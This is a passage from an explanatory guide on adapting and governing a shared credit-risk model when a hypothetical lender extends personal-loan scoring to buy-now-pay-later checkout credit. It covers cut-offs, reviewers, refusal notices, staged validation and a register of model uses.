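| 1,831 | 0.157 | 0.272 | 0.301 |
| 6,686 | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.287 |
| 12,114 | −0.191 | 0.331 | 0.334 |
| 13,794 | 0.196 | 0.351 | 0.350 |

In the last row, the unchanged model ranked borrowers 44% less well than a model built for the product. In the third row, its average Gini was below zero, so it tended to rate the worse borrowers as safer. A model moved from credit card refinancing to car loans had a Gini of 0.262, against 0.436 for a purpose-built model. The unchanged models were also unstable. The car loan result varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 0.355) that a lender testing the model once could have got a very different result.

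More recent work on loans from the same platform found no such loss. Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, trained three types of model on 80,634 debt consolidation loans from 2013 and applied them to 32,804 credit card loans from the same year. The best model had an AUC of 0.653 on the card loans and 0.652 on a general sample of 2013 loans. Models trained directly on the card loans did no better on average.

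The two results are compatible if it matters how different the products are. Consolidating debts and refinancing a credit card are much the same thing, while a small business borrows for different reasons and repays from different income. The type of model may matter too, since Shoeibi and colleagues didn't use neural networks. Both studies compared instalment loans from a single platform, grouped by purpose. Neither tested a change as large as going from a 36-month loan to a purchase repaid over six months.

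A model can also rank people correctly and still get the level of risk wrong. When Shoeibi and colleagues applied their 2013 models to loans from 2016, the ranking held, but the default rate in the data had risen from 15.6% to 23.3% and the predictions were off by seven or eight percentage points on average. Shifting all the predictions until their average matched the new default rate cut the error to between 0.5 and 3 points. That correction used the outcomes of the 2016 loans, and a lender has no such outcomes when it launches a product. Part of the rise may be an artefact of the dataset, which leaves out loans that were still running.

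Repayment depends on the product as well as the borrower. CFPB's *Consumer Use of Buy Now, Pay Later and Other Unsecured Debt* (2025) matched credit records with applications to six large American checkout lenders. Borrowers defaulted on 2% of their checkout loans and on 10% of the credit cards they held in the same period. Even borrowers with the lowest scores, or with no score, repaid 96% of the time. The CFPB thinks this is probably because most of these lenders collect payments automatically. Its figures cover interest-free loans that typically ended after six weeks, with an average purchase of $142, so the invented lender can't assume 96% repayment on loans of up to €1,500 over six months. But it should expect a score of 585 to indicate a different risk of default at the checkout.

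### Choosing a new outcome to predict

The model predicts serious arrears, about three months of missed payments, within 12 months. A shopper who buys a €90 coat in three monthly instalments would have to miss all three to count as a bad borrower. The lender would therefore see higher losses in its accounts than it would expect from the arrears rate. It would also learn too slowly, because by the time January's loans have 12-month results, those loans should have been over for at least six months and the lender will have approved a year's worth of new ones.

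A better outcome to predict for this product is whether any amount becomes 60 days overdue within eight months of the purchase. The last instalment falls due by month six, so eight months gives every payment time to become 60 days overdue. The old model can't predict this outcome directly. Until analysts refit it, they can use its score only to rank shoppers, and have to measure how often shoppers in each score band become overdue under the new definition.

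Some of the model's inputs also change meaning. *FICO Debuts Credit Scores with BNPL Data* (Nawrocki, 2025) reports that FICO found people often open many checkout loans within a short period, so it groups those loans when calculating its new scores. According to FICO's own account of the product, *Modernizing Credit Scoring for the BNPL Era*, the approach kept its predictive power in tests on more than 500,000 consumers. A model fitted to personal loan applicants may treat three new accounts in three months as a sign of trouble, even when the shopper has just bought shoes, a kettle and a coat. If the invented lender reports each purchase as a new account, its best customers' scores will fall every time they shop, so it should count a shopper's checkout loans as one account.

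A checkout lender's model can miss debt that shoppers owe to other checkout lenders. In the CFPB's data, 33% of borrowers had loans from several checkout lenders at once at some point in 2022, and most of the loans didn't appear in credit records. The lender therefore needs to ask shoppers about their other checkout loans and limit the total each person can owe it.

### Moving the cut-offs and the referral band

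The old 20% cut-off suits a loan on which a bad outcome costs about four times what a good one earns. The general rule is:

break-even risk = profit on a good loan ÷ (profit on a good loan + loss on a bad loan)

Suppose the average checkout loan is €300, and the lender earns €15 if the shopper repays and loses €135 if they don't. The break-even risk is 15 ÷ (15 + 135), or 10%. The lender can accept only half as much risk as before, so a manager might conclude the cut-off has to go up.

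That would be a mistake if shoppers with the same score are much safer on the new product. Suppose a limited launch, described below, gives these results:

| Score band | Personal loans: serious arrears within 12 months | Checkout credit: 60 days overdue within eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Below 550 | 45% (estimate) | 18% |
| 550 to 599 | 30% (estimate) | 7% |
| 600 to 699 | 12% | 5% |
| 700 to 779 | 5% | 2.5% |
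| 780 and above | 2% | 1% |

Under the old cut-off, the lender would refuse the 92,000 shoppers who score 550 to 599, although their risk as a group is within its new limit. The referral band is also in the wrong place, because reviewers would spend 20,000 hours a year on shoppers scoring 600 to 699, whose average risk is half the limit. Hiring 15 people would only have helped the lender review the wrong files.

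The risk now crosses 10% at a score of about 550. The lender could refuse shoppers below 540, refer those from 540 to 559 and approve the rest. If the referral band holds 6% of applications and 10% fall below it, the lender would refuse 40,000, refer 24,000 and approve 336,000. That 84% approval rate is close to the 79% reported for American lenders in the CFPB's 2022 data, though it would have looked reckless for personal loans.

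About 4% of the approved loans would default. That average looks comfortable, but it is a poor guide to the default rate among shoppers who score 560. Fair4All Finance makes the same point about reports that cover all loans together, and recommends looking at the default rate in each score band.

Reviews are also expensive compared with the loans. At €30 an hour, a 12-minute review costs €6, or 40% of the profit on an average good loan. Managers will be tempted to shorten the reviews or refuse the whole band. A better way to save time is to give reviewers more useful options. The CFPB found that checkout lenders increasingly made counteroffers, such as a smaller loan or a larger first payment, instead of refusing. A reviewer who can't justify €400 could offer €150 on the spot. A counteroffer made by software is still an automated decision that limits credit, so the shopper needs the same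 reasons and the same way to challenge it as after a refusal.

### Override grounds and reviewers' training

The lender's override policy allows exceptions only for loans of up to €5,000, which no longer restricts anything because the largest checkout loan is €1,500. The permitted grounds for an override also need checking. A signed contract for a job that starts in three months is good evidence that an applicant can repay a 36-month loan, but much weaker evidence for a loan that is half over by then. Checkout credit also needs new grounds. For example, some shoppers stop paying because they returned the goods and the shop was slow to refund them, but the lender's records show them as in arrears.

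Shops will ask for exceptions because they earn money on each sale and carry none of the credit risk. The lender would see a cluster of overrides from a few partners. It should accept requests only from shoppers, lower the limit to €300 and keep the second signature.

Reviewers know the common problems in personal loan files, such as missing card limits and payslips that don't match the form. In checkout lending they will see more shoppers with almost no file, more cases of several small loans opened in one month and more disputes about returned goods. Their catch rate of 30 out of 50 on personal loans doesn't measure how well they will spot errors in these cases, so the lender needs a new set of 150 planted files in the same mix as before. Reviewers should practise on the new files before they decide real applications, and the lender should set the pass mark in advance.

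### Reasons for shoppers without a credit card

Card use is the first reason listed in a fifth of the lender's personal loan refusals, but many shoppers have never had a card. According to *Including BNPL transaction data in credit history*, an analysis by Poland's credit bureau, BIK, checkout credit was the first financial product for more than 16% of new customers on the Polish market in 2025, and over 55% of those people were 24 or younger.

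The lender's current definition of card use replaces a missing card limit with the highest past balance, but someone who has never had a card has neither. If the software sets their card use to 100%, a 19-year-old with no card gets a notice saying that they are using all of their card credit. The fault may not show up in the weekly report on reason codes, because card use could still be the top reason in about 20% of refusals. A rule that holds any notice mentioning a card when the bureau file doesn't contain one will catch it.

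Because the false 100% also lowered the score, analysts have to correct the model as well as the wording. They have to give "no card" its own value and validate the result as a new version. *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration* (2026) explains why such groups need a separate test. A model can get worse even if the link between people's data and their repayment hasn't changed, because it is now used to score kinds of people who were rare in its training data.

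FinRegLab notes that broad descriptions can help people with little credit history but are less useful to people with a long one. The notice to the 19-year-old might say: "We found no record of past borrowing, so we relied mainly on the income and expenses you gave us. Your expenses left too little for the monthly payments." The lender also has to rank the reasons for a refusal by comparing refused shoppers with approved shoppers. If it keeps the old comparison group, it will tell young shoppers that their credit history is short compared with that of people borrowing for a kitchen.

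### Challenging a refusal at a shop's checkout

When a lender refuses a personal loan, the applicant gets a letter from a company they chose to apply to. A refused shopper may see only "this payment method is not available" on the shop's page. They may not know that a lender has assessed them, or which one, and will probably pay by card or leave. Suppose the lender expects 4,200 of the 140,000 refused shoppers to challenge the decision, but only 420 do. A manager could take that 0.3% rate as a sign that the decisions were accurate, when most shoppers didn't know they could object.

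To check whether refused shoppers understand the decision, the lender can phone 50 of them and ask who refused them and why. If few can answer, it has to redesign the refusal screen. The screen should name the lender, give the main reason and link to a page where the shopper can reply. The lender should send the full notice by email or text message. Shop staff need to know where to send people who ask, but the shop doesn't need to know the reason for the refusal.

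A shopper contesting a refusal needs a faster answer than a kitchen-loan applicant does, because the coat may sell out, so ten working days is too slow. The lender could aim to answer within one working day and, if it reverses the refusal, give the shopper an approval valid for 30 days in any partner shop.

At €30 an hour, a 40-minute challenge costs €20, more than the lender earns on an average good loan. The lender therefore loses money on most challenges, even successful ones, and has a commercial reason to keep the challenge process hard to find. The fair way to budget for challenges is to treat them as a cost of refusing 40,000 people automatically. If the clearer screen doubles the challenge rate to 6%, the 2,400 challenges will take 1,600 hours. Adding 4,800 hours for referrals and 150 for planted files and a sample of refusals brings the total to 6,550 hours, or 4.4 reviewers. The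 lender should hire five, in addition to the three who handle personal loans.

### Records and review dates

The decision record needs new fields for the shop, the instalment plan, any counteroffer and the screen the shopper saw. Without a record of the screen, the lender can prove which reason code its system chose but not whether the shop's website displayed it. The lender should leave out the contents of the basket, because a purchase from a pharmacy can reveal an illness. The replay test needs its own sample of checkout decisions.

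The review timetable for personal loans is too slow for the volume of checkout credit. A data fault that reaches eight people a day on personal loans would reach 32 on checkout credit. The lender should check missing data, notices and referral times daily during the launch and weekly after that. It can count missed first instalments after about a month, loans 30 days overdue every month, and final results after eight months. The CFPB found that checkout borrowing spikes in the holiday season, so the lender should do its yearly validation in early autumn and shouldn't change cut-offs in November or December, when any mistake would affect the most people.

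### The order of work

The Federal Reserve's 2026 guidance says that effective model development generally starts with a clear statement of purpose. For the invented lender it could be: "Credit of €50 to €1,500 for consumers in Ireland buying from our partner shops, repaid by automatic payment within six months. The model ranks shoppers by the risk that any amount is 60 days overdue within eight months." Automatic payment belongs in the statement because the risk figures may depend on it. Each later stage then has a condition for starting and a condition for stopping:

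| Stage | Start when | Stop or go back if |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose statement | A manager proposes the product | Nobody will take responsibility for it or set a risk limit |
| 2. Duties | The responsible manager has signed the statement | The lender has no legal ground for automatic decisions, or shops won't show its refusal screen |
| 3. Validation | Lawyers have listed the duties, and analysts have found outcomes for similar loans | A simple scorecard ranks checkout borrowers better than the old model |
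| 4. Controls | Validators have written down where the model works and where it doesn't | Reviewers catch fewer than 35 of 50 planted errors that hurt applicants |
| 5. Trial run | Every control has a named owner and the extra reviewers have started | A refused shopper gets no notice, or a stored decision gives a different score on replay |
| 6. Limited launch | Reviewers have decided 2,500 trial applications and staff have fixed the faults they found | More than 10% of a month's loans to people scoring 600 or more are 30 days overdue |
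| 7. Full launch | All loans from the limited launch have eight-month results, and five reviewers are at work | The time per referral drops below 10 minutes, or the arrears rate of any approved band passes 10% |

Validation at stage 3 is difficult because the lender has no checkout loans of its own. It can ask a credit bureau for anonymised files of people who took out checkout loans elsewhere, with the outcomes of those loans. That should work in Poland, where lending institutions began full reporting of these loans to BIK in May 2023. In the United States, most of the loans in the CFPB's study were missing from credit records. If no such data exist, validators can only check the inputs and count how many shoppers resemble past borrowers, so the limited launch should be smaller.

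In the trial run, the reviewers decide every application from one shop while the model scores them without showing the reviewers its scores. The 2,500 decisions take 500 hours at 12 minutes each. The run tests the notices, the records and the queue, because that is too few decisions to learn much about arrears and the results come too late anyway.

In the limited launch, the lender accepts 4,000 applications a month for three months. The system approves the 7,800 people who score 600 or more, provided they pass a check of their income and expenses. It also approves a random 1,000 of those scoring 550 to 599 and a random 500 of those below 550, with loans of no more than €150 each. Without these random approvals, the lender would again have no repayment record for the people it refuses.

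The experiment is cheap because the loans are small. If profits and losses shrink in proportion to the loan, the lender loses about €3,000 on the 500 riskiest shoppers and earns about €2,250 on the other 1,000. If 7% of those 1,000 fall behind, the true arrears rate probably lies between 5.4% and 8.6%, below the 10% limit. But about 90 of the 500 riskiest shoppers will fall behind. All 500 should have to pass the same check of income and expenses, and the lender shouldn't charge them late fees, because it is lending to them in order to learn.

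The lender then uses the results to decide what to do with the model. Shoeibi and colleagues suggest routine monitoring if the ranking and the predicted rates both hold, recalibration if only the rates are wrong, and retraining or escalation if the rates stay wrong after recalibration and a model built on the new loans ranks people much better. They treat the ranking as stable if AUC falls by less than 0.02 and as degraded if it falls by 0.05 or more. They haven't tested whether the suggested actions are right for a lender. When they altered the outcomes to test their checks, the checks responded clearly only to the largest change, and only for one type of model, so a clean result doesn't rule out smaller problems. In the example, arrears fall steadily as the scores rise but the arrears rates are far from the old ones, so the lender recalibrates.

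Managers may object to waiting eight months for results. The Federal Reserve's guidance allows for cases where a bank urgently needs a model before validation is complete, and suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The lender could keep accepting 4,000 applications a month while it waits. If it lends under the limited launch from July to September 2027, the last results will arrive at the end of May 2028. The EU's high-risk duties will have started by then, and a significant redesign based on those results would make the model subject to them.

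### Reusing the model, building a new one or letting people decide

If people decided all 400,000 applications at 12 minutes each, the lender would need 53 reviewers, and shoppers would have to wait for an answer. The reviewers' decisions also wouldn't produce the data the lender needs, because the lender would learn only about the applicants they approved. But reviewers are useful in the trial run, where they may notice problems nobody thought to test for.

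A new model built for checkout credit would be the best choice if the lender had the data. *Risk, Data, Alignment*, a study of credit scoring in Kenya, describes how lenders work around a lack of data.

An interviewee in *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026) explained that a lender has no example data before it launches, so "you have to start with some hypothesis". That hypothesis can be an expert scorecard, which assigns points based on experienced lenders' judgment instead of past loans. According to Suryanto and colleagues, the lender usually then collects outcomes under the expert rules, trains a model on them, compares the model with the rules, and keeps the better one or combines them. In the meantime, lenders often charge more or lend less because they can't test the rules.

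The FDIC's normal minimum for building a model is 1,000 bad accounts. The limited launch produces about 400, which is enough to set cut-offs but not to build a new model. After the full launch, the lender makes 28,000 loans a month and about 4% go bad, so the first month's loans will have produced more than 1,000 bad accounts eight months later. The lender could then start building a dedicated model, about nine months after the full launch.

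Until then, the experiments on small-business loans support reusing part of the old model. Retraining only the last layer of the network gave the best average result with 1,831 new loans, but the advantage had disappeared by 13,794. Even with 1,831 loans, the gain was small compared with the variation between runs. Retraining more layers generally did worse. The invented lender's model consists of decision trees, which have no last layer to retrain, but the lender could get a similar effect by feeding the old score into a small scorecard with a few checkout inputs, such as purchase size.

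Reusing old loans as training data also requires care. In another of their tests, Suryanto and colleagues rescaled the old data to resemble the new product's. Rescaling every input cut the AUC by 0.177, while rescaling only inputs such as income and loan size, and leaving the borrowers' credit history unchanged, raised it by 0.026.

The invented lender should keep the old model's ranking for now, rebuild the controls around it and set a date for replacing it. If a simple scorecard beats the old model at stage 3, the lender should launch with the scorecard instead. It needs the new controls in both cases, because refused shoppers still have to know whom to call.

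### The controls before and after

| Control | Setting for personal loans | What fails at the checkout | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome | Serious arrears within 12 months | Loans end before the lender learns how they went | Any amount 60 days overdue within eight months |
| Cut-offs | Refuse below 600, approve from 700 | 92,000 refusals in a band within the risk limit | Refuse below 540, approve from 560 |
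| Referral band | 600 to 699; 15,000 files a year | 100,000 files, or 29 seconds each | 540 to 559; 24,000 files a year |
| Reviewers | Three | 15.2 needed under the old cut-offs | Five more, for checkout credit |
| Override grounds | Facts such as a new job; loans up to 5,000 | The limit exceeds the largest loan, and shops ask for favours | Add returned goods; loans up to €300; no requests from shops |
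| Reviewers' training | Card limits, payslips, mistaken identity | Reviewers don't know the new errors | 150 planted checkout files before the trial run |
| Reason codes | Card use often comes first | Shoppers without a card get a false reason | A "no card" value, new wording and a new comparison group |
| Challenge route | Notice from the lender; reply in ten working days | Shoppers don't know who refused them | Lender's name and a link on the screen; reply in one working day |
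| Records | Data, model, rules and notice | No proof of what the shopper saw | Add the shop, instalment plan, counteroffer and screen |
| Review dates | Weekly, quarterly and yearly; arrears after 12 months | Faults reach four times as many people a day | Daily during launch, then weekly; arrears after one, three and eight months |

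## Keeping the controls aligned when products share a model

Each of the invented lender's two products has its own cut-offs, reviewers and notices, but one credit model produces the scores for both. Both sets of controls fit that model when checkout credit launches. After that, either team can request changes to the model, and any change affects both products.

### A correction made for checkout credit

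The lender already counts a shopper's checkout loans as one account. Suppose some months after the full launch, its analysts do the same for loans from rival checkout lenders and refit the model. In the old version, a new account was only a mild warning, because a pair of shoes bought in instalments counted as much as a new credit card. With the small purchases grouped, the accounts that remain are a stronger sign of trouble, so the refitted model takes off more points for each one. Shoppers' scores become more accurate, but a personal-loan applicant who opened two credit cards in the spring and has never used checkout credit drops from 710 to 695.

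Suppose 4,000 of the 100,000 people who apply for personal loans each year fall below 700 this way, and nobody else crosses a cut-off. The system used to approve them immediately and now refers them to a reviewer. At 12 minutes a file, they add 800 hours of work a year, or about half of one reviewer's time. Nobody told the review team about the change, and its three reviewers have only about 500 hours to spare.

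The weekly report would quickly show the referral rate rising from 15% to 19%, above the 17.5% limit. But the personal-loan team would probably look first for a fault at the bureau or a change in its applicants, since nothing in its own product has changed.

The applicants lose out too. Reviewers agree with the score on about 80% of referrals. If they approve 80% of these files, they will refuse 800 people a year whom the lender would have approved before. The new scores may also be more accurate for personal loans, which would make some of those refusals right, but the lender can't tell because the analysts tested the new version only on shoppers.

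Software engineers have known about this problem for more than a decade. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt et al., 2015) draws on experience at Google to describe the problems that arise later when such systems are built quickly. One of its principles is "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A model mixes its inputs, so changing one can alter the weight of all the others.

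### How the other controls drift

Shared reason texts cause errors that no test of the model will find. For example, the checkout team might change "You have opened several credit accounts recently" to "You have several instalment plans running", which is clearer for shoppers. A personal loan applicant with two new credit cards would then get a false reason. If this reason appears on 6% of the 30,000 automatic refusals of personal loans, the lender sends 1,800 wrong notices a year. The perturbation test described earlier would not catch any of them, because it checks the data behind a reason, not its wording.

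Results for the two products also arrive at different times. If the new version goes live in January, the lender has final results for that month's checkout loans in September, but not for its personal loans until the following January. A committee that meets in October will see a successful change and may approve another. The personal-loan arrears will then reflect both changes, and their effects will be hard to separate.

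If analysts refit the model on both products, the larger number of bad accounts from checkout credit will tilt it further toward shoppers. On the earlier figures, checkout credit produces about 13,400 bad accounts a year and personal loans about 3,000, so four in five of the bad accounts would come from shoppers. The two groups also have different definitions of "bad".

Reviewers who switch products bring habits with them. In December the lender might move two personal-loan reviewers to checkout credit, where they learn to offer €150 to anyone they can't approve for €400. Back on personal loans in January, one of them offers €3,000 to someone who needs €8,000 for a kitchen, leaving the applicant in debt and without enough money to finish it. A reviewer who has spent more than a few weeks on the other product should work through some planted files before returning to real ones. Working through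 twenty files takes four hours.

Decisions on one product can also become training data for the other. Most people who accepted €150 repaid it, so they enter the records as good accounts. A model trained on those records may rate similar people as safe for an €8,000 loan. Analysts can prevent this by recording what the shopper asked for and what the lender offered, and by leaving reduced loans out of the personal-loan data.

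The products also affect each other through the credit bureau. When the checkout team approves more shoppers, more personal loan applicants have instalment plans on their files. Sculley and colleagues call this a hidden feedback loop, in which two systems influence each other through the outside world.

Users that nobody has recorded are harder to deal with. Suppose the marketing team finds the saved scores in a database and starts mailing loan offers to shoppers above 720. Sculley and colleagues (2015) call such users undeclared consumers of the model's output and consider them "expensive at best and dangerous at worst", because any change to the model can affect work its owners don't know about. After the refit, a score of 720 no longer means what it did when the marketing team started using it. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo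 and colleagues, 2026), a review of 60 studies, still lists undeclared consumers among 31 types of technical debt.

### Updates from suppliers

A lender that buys a model uses the same one as other companies. FinRegLab notes that lenders of all sizes use the FICO and VantageScore credit scores for some purposes, and that smaller banks may buy a complete machine-learning model because they lack the data to build one. The supplier tests an update on its customers as a whole and can't know every way they use the score.

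*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) measured this kind of sharing among employers. It found 42 models from the supplier pymetrics that served positions at more than one company, and 142 pairs of employers that shared at least one model. The practical effect on applicants was small because very few of them applied to two employers that used the same model. A supplier's update to a shared model would still reach both employers.

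Suppose the hypothetical lender buys a model that estimates income. The personal-loan team signed the contract, so the supplier emails them about a new version. They test it on salaried borrowers in their thirties and accept it. The checkout team, whose shoppers are often students with two part-time jobs, learns of the new version only when its refusal rate changes.

Lenders can ask a supplier for notice of every update, a period when both versions run side by side, and the right to stay on the old version for some months. FinRegLab lists communication about updates among the things to ask about before signing, but says that suppliers vary widely in what they will share. A small lender may not have the bargaining power to get all of these terms, but it can still, at no cost, send notices to a shared address that every product's team reads.

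Suppliers also depend on other suppliers, especially for language models that read documents. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced the origins of four language-model releases and found that 75–82% of the verified dependencies came from outside the organisation that made the model. Many entered through data that another model had generated or filtered, so they don't appear as copied code. *Model Maps* (2026) found more unnamed sources behind closed models than behind open ones. Even when people know where a reused model came from, they may not record it properly. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (2025) found that open-source projects were inconsistent in how they specified reused models across code, documentation and settings.

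A lender can't trace all that, but it can watch for the effects. It could keep 200 payslips with known figures and run them through the document reader every week. If the answers change without an announced update, the lender should stop relying on the reader until the supplier explains why.

### What the public record contains

Few documented cases involve a lender's controls failing because a credit model spread from one product to another. The closest recent case with a named company is that of Earnest, an American student lender that agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. The state announced the settlement in July 2025 (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denies the allegations and settled without a court ruling on them.

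According to the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's settlement with Earnest, the company offered personal loans, student loan refinancing and, from 2019, new student loans. Until 2018 its underwriters could in practice override the model, but Earnest had no written policy on when they should and did not routinely record overrides. The state alleges that Earnest then designed the model for new student loans, partly or wholly, to replicate its refinancing decisions. If so, Earnest built the inconsistencies of its refinancing underwriters into the model for new student loans.

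Other allegations concern the controls around the models:

- Until June 2023 Earnest automatically refused applicants who had no green card, the American permit for permanent residence. The rule turned away Massachusetts applicants for all three products.
- Employees who refused someone by hand picked the reasons from a menu. Some versions of the menu lacked inputs that the student-loan models used, such as school rank, so employees chose a different reason.
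- Earnest's policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with its fair lending policy. The compliance officer never received one.

The last allegation is probably the most useful to other lenders, because it describes a control that was documented but not carried out. A compliance officer who has received no certificates after several new criteria were introduced should ask why.

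The settlement requires Earnest to list its models at least once a year, with their training data, the dates they were in use and the results of fair lending tests. The company must also name a steward for its automatic refusal rules. But the required fields don't include the products that each model or rule serves. The settlement's examples of events that should trigger extra testing include new and updated models but not new uses of existing ones, though a material change in business practices requires a new list. An inventory with only those fields could fail to reveal the problem that the state says it found in the student-loan model.

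Part of the case rested on unequal effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. Federal regulators have since abandoned such claims, but states may still pursue them. The Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that 14 state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to protections against such effects.

Supervisors have published findings about AI inventories, but not about failures. The *Information Paper on AI Risk Management* (2024), on banks in Singapore, reports that most had a formal inventory of their AI, which generally recorded the approved scope of use. Only a few used it to monitor how their models depended on each other, and a small number still kept it in spreadsheets, which easily go out of date. One bank had built a separate inventory of uses and linked it to its records of models, data and technology. In corporate lending,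 The Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) says that AI tools often start scoring borrowers without anyone formally adding them to the credit policy, the model inventory or the validation programme. This is a law firm's impression, given without a count.

### A register of uses

A list of models has one line for the invented lender's credit model. A register of uses has a line for each thing that people do with it:

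| Use | Owner | Controls that depend on the score | Approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, refer or refuse personal loans | Head of personal lending | Cut-offs 600 and 700, three reviewers, loan reason texts | 12 months after validation |
| Approve, refer or refuse checkout credit | Head of checkout credit | Cut-offs 540 and 560, five reviewers, checkout reason texts | 6 months after full launch |
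| Choose shoppers who get loan offers | None | A limit of 720 that marketing chose | Never approved |

The owner has to be someone who answers for the product's results and can refuse a change to the model. An analyst who maintains the model can't do this job, because their work is to improve the model as a whole.

Financial institutions in Singapore will soon need something close to this register. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that from October 2027 they must keep an inventory of their AI that lists approved modes of use and the people accountable. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026) adds that an institution should consider limiting, suspending or replacing a supplier's service if the supplier's risks are too high. In November, American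 bank examiners received a framework that rates the risk of generative and agentic AI by its use. The Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top risk tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the one below. Ordinary credit models stay under the Federal Reserve's April guidance, which asks banks to consider the combined risk from models that depend on each other or on the same data.

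Setting up the register takes a few days. Keeping it complete is harder, since the marketing team never thought of its mailing list as a use of a credit model. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, because engineers under deadline pressure will use whatever signal is easiest to reach. The lender can program the system to release a score only to software that sends a use number from the register. This will annoy people with good reasons to look at scores, and someone can still export scores to a spreadsheet. Analysts can therefore compare the number of scores retrieved each month with the number that the registered uses should need.

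### Notice, tests and end dates

Before changing a shared model, input, rule or reason text, the analysts should notify every owner in the register and wait for each to agree. Ten working days is a reasonable notice period, but the fault keeps harming people in the meantime. A data fault that affects 32 shoppers a day would affect another 320. In urgent cases, the lender can install the correction for checkout credit alone and leave personal loans on the old version until the personal loans owner has reviewed the change.

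The owner needs test results for their own product. The most useful is what FinRegLab calls a "swapset" analysis, which shows whom a new model would approve or reject compared with the old one. For example, an analyst runs both versions on the last quarter's 25,000 personal-loan applications and finds 1,000 that move from approval to referral. The test might take a day and would cost far less than the extra referrals, which would add €24,000 a year in reviewers' time at €30 an hour. The head of personal lending can then hire another reviewer, ask for a lower approval cut-off, or reject the change.

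Analysts will want to reuse old test results, since repeating every test for every product is slow. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla (2026), in *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, measured how often this goes wrong by replaying 38,083 changes in 714 public machine-learning projects. They used the usual rule of rerunning a step only if one of its declared inputs has changed. The rule saved 83.4% of the work, but in 3.3% of the changes it reused a step after a change to code or settings missing from its declared inputs. This affected 31% of the projects, and the steps that evaluate models were the most exposed. Tracing each step's code automatically cut these errors to 0.4% of changes and still saved 81.6% of the work. These are public projects, so the rates at a bank could be quite different.

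They also built a release gate, a program that blocks a new version unless every required test has a valid, up-to-date result for that exact version and its intended use. The gate stopped eight of nine kinds of error or tampering, compared with one for a gate that accepted the testing plan without checking it. No gate could catch a dependency that nobody had declared. Rerunning a random share of the reused tests helps a little. If the lender reruns 10% and a hidden dependency affects ten releases, the chance of missing it every time is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

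Each approval should also have an end date, so that a use nobody is watching stops. A forgotten renewal could halt a product on a busy Saturday, so the software should warn the owner three months ahead, and a senior manager should be able to grant one 30-day extension. If the approval still isn't renewed, the shops should stop offering the instalment option. Reviewers could not handle every application at checkout volumes, and withdrawing the option is better than refusing shoppers for a reason that has nothing to do with them.

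### One shared model or separate copies

| | One shared model | A copy for each product |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for one product | Moves the scores in both | Moves the scores in one |
| A fault in an input | One correction, tested for both | Two corrections, and someone may forget the second |
| Training data | More loans, mostly from checkout credit | Fewer loans, all from the right product |
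| Yearly validation | One model, two uses | Two models |
| A person whom the model misjudges | Probably two refusals | Possibly two different answers |

The last row relates to the debate about algorithmic monoculture, in which a single algorithm makes all the decisions of one kind. Many scholars fear that the same people would then be rejected everywhere, but Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture raises this risk. Using different models within a single lender seems to have little benefit anyway. The kitchen applicant's missing card limit came from the bureau, so it would lower their score in both copies of the model.

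A third arrangement is the small checkout scorecard built on top of the old score, suggested earlier as a stopgap. Sculley and colleagues warn against building up such layers, which they call correction cascades. The scorecard adapts to the old model's mistakes, so correcting those mistakes can make the checkout decisions worse, and eventually people become afraid to improve either part. Sculley and colleagues suggest adding inputs that let one model tell the two cases apart, or accepting the cost of a separate model.

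Sharing a model makes sense for the invented lender only until checkout credit has enough bad accounts to support its own model, about nine months after the full launch. Until then, the lender can keep personal loans on the old version and use the corrected version for checkout credit.

However, a frozen version becomes outdated and needs its own yearly validation. Freezing the personal-loan copy may also avoid some legal duties, because an unchanged copy would probably stay outside the AI Act's high-risk requirements even after a redesign brought the checkout copy under them. Avoiding those duties is a poor reason to leave a known error in the personal-loan copy.

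Products with separate models would still share the bureau's data, and probably some reason texts and reviewers. The register should list these too, so that an analyst who finds a card limit missing from one product's data knows whom to call about the other product.
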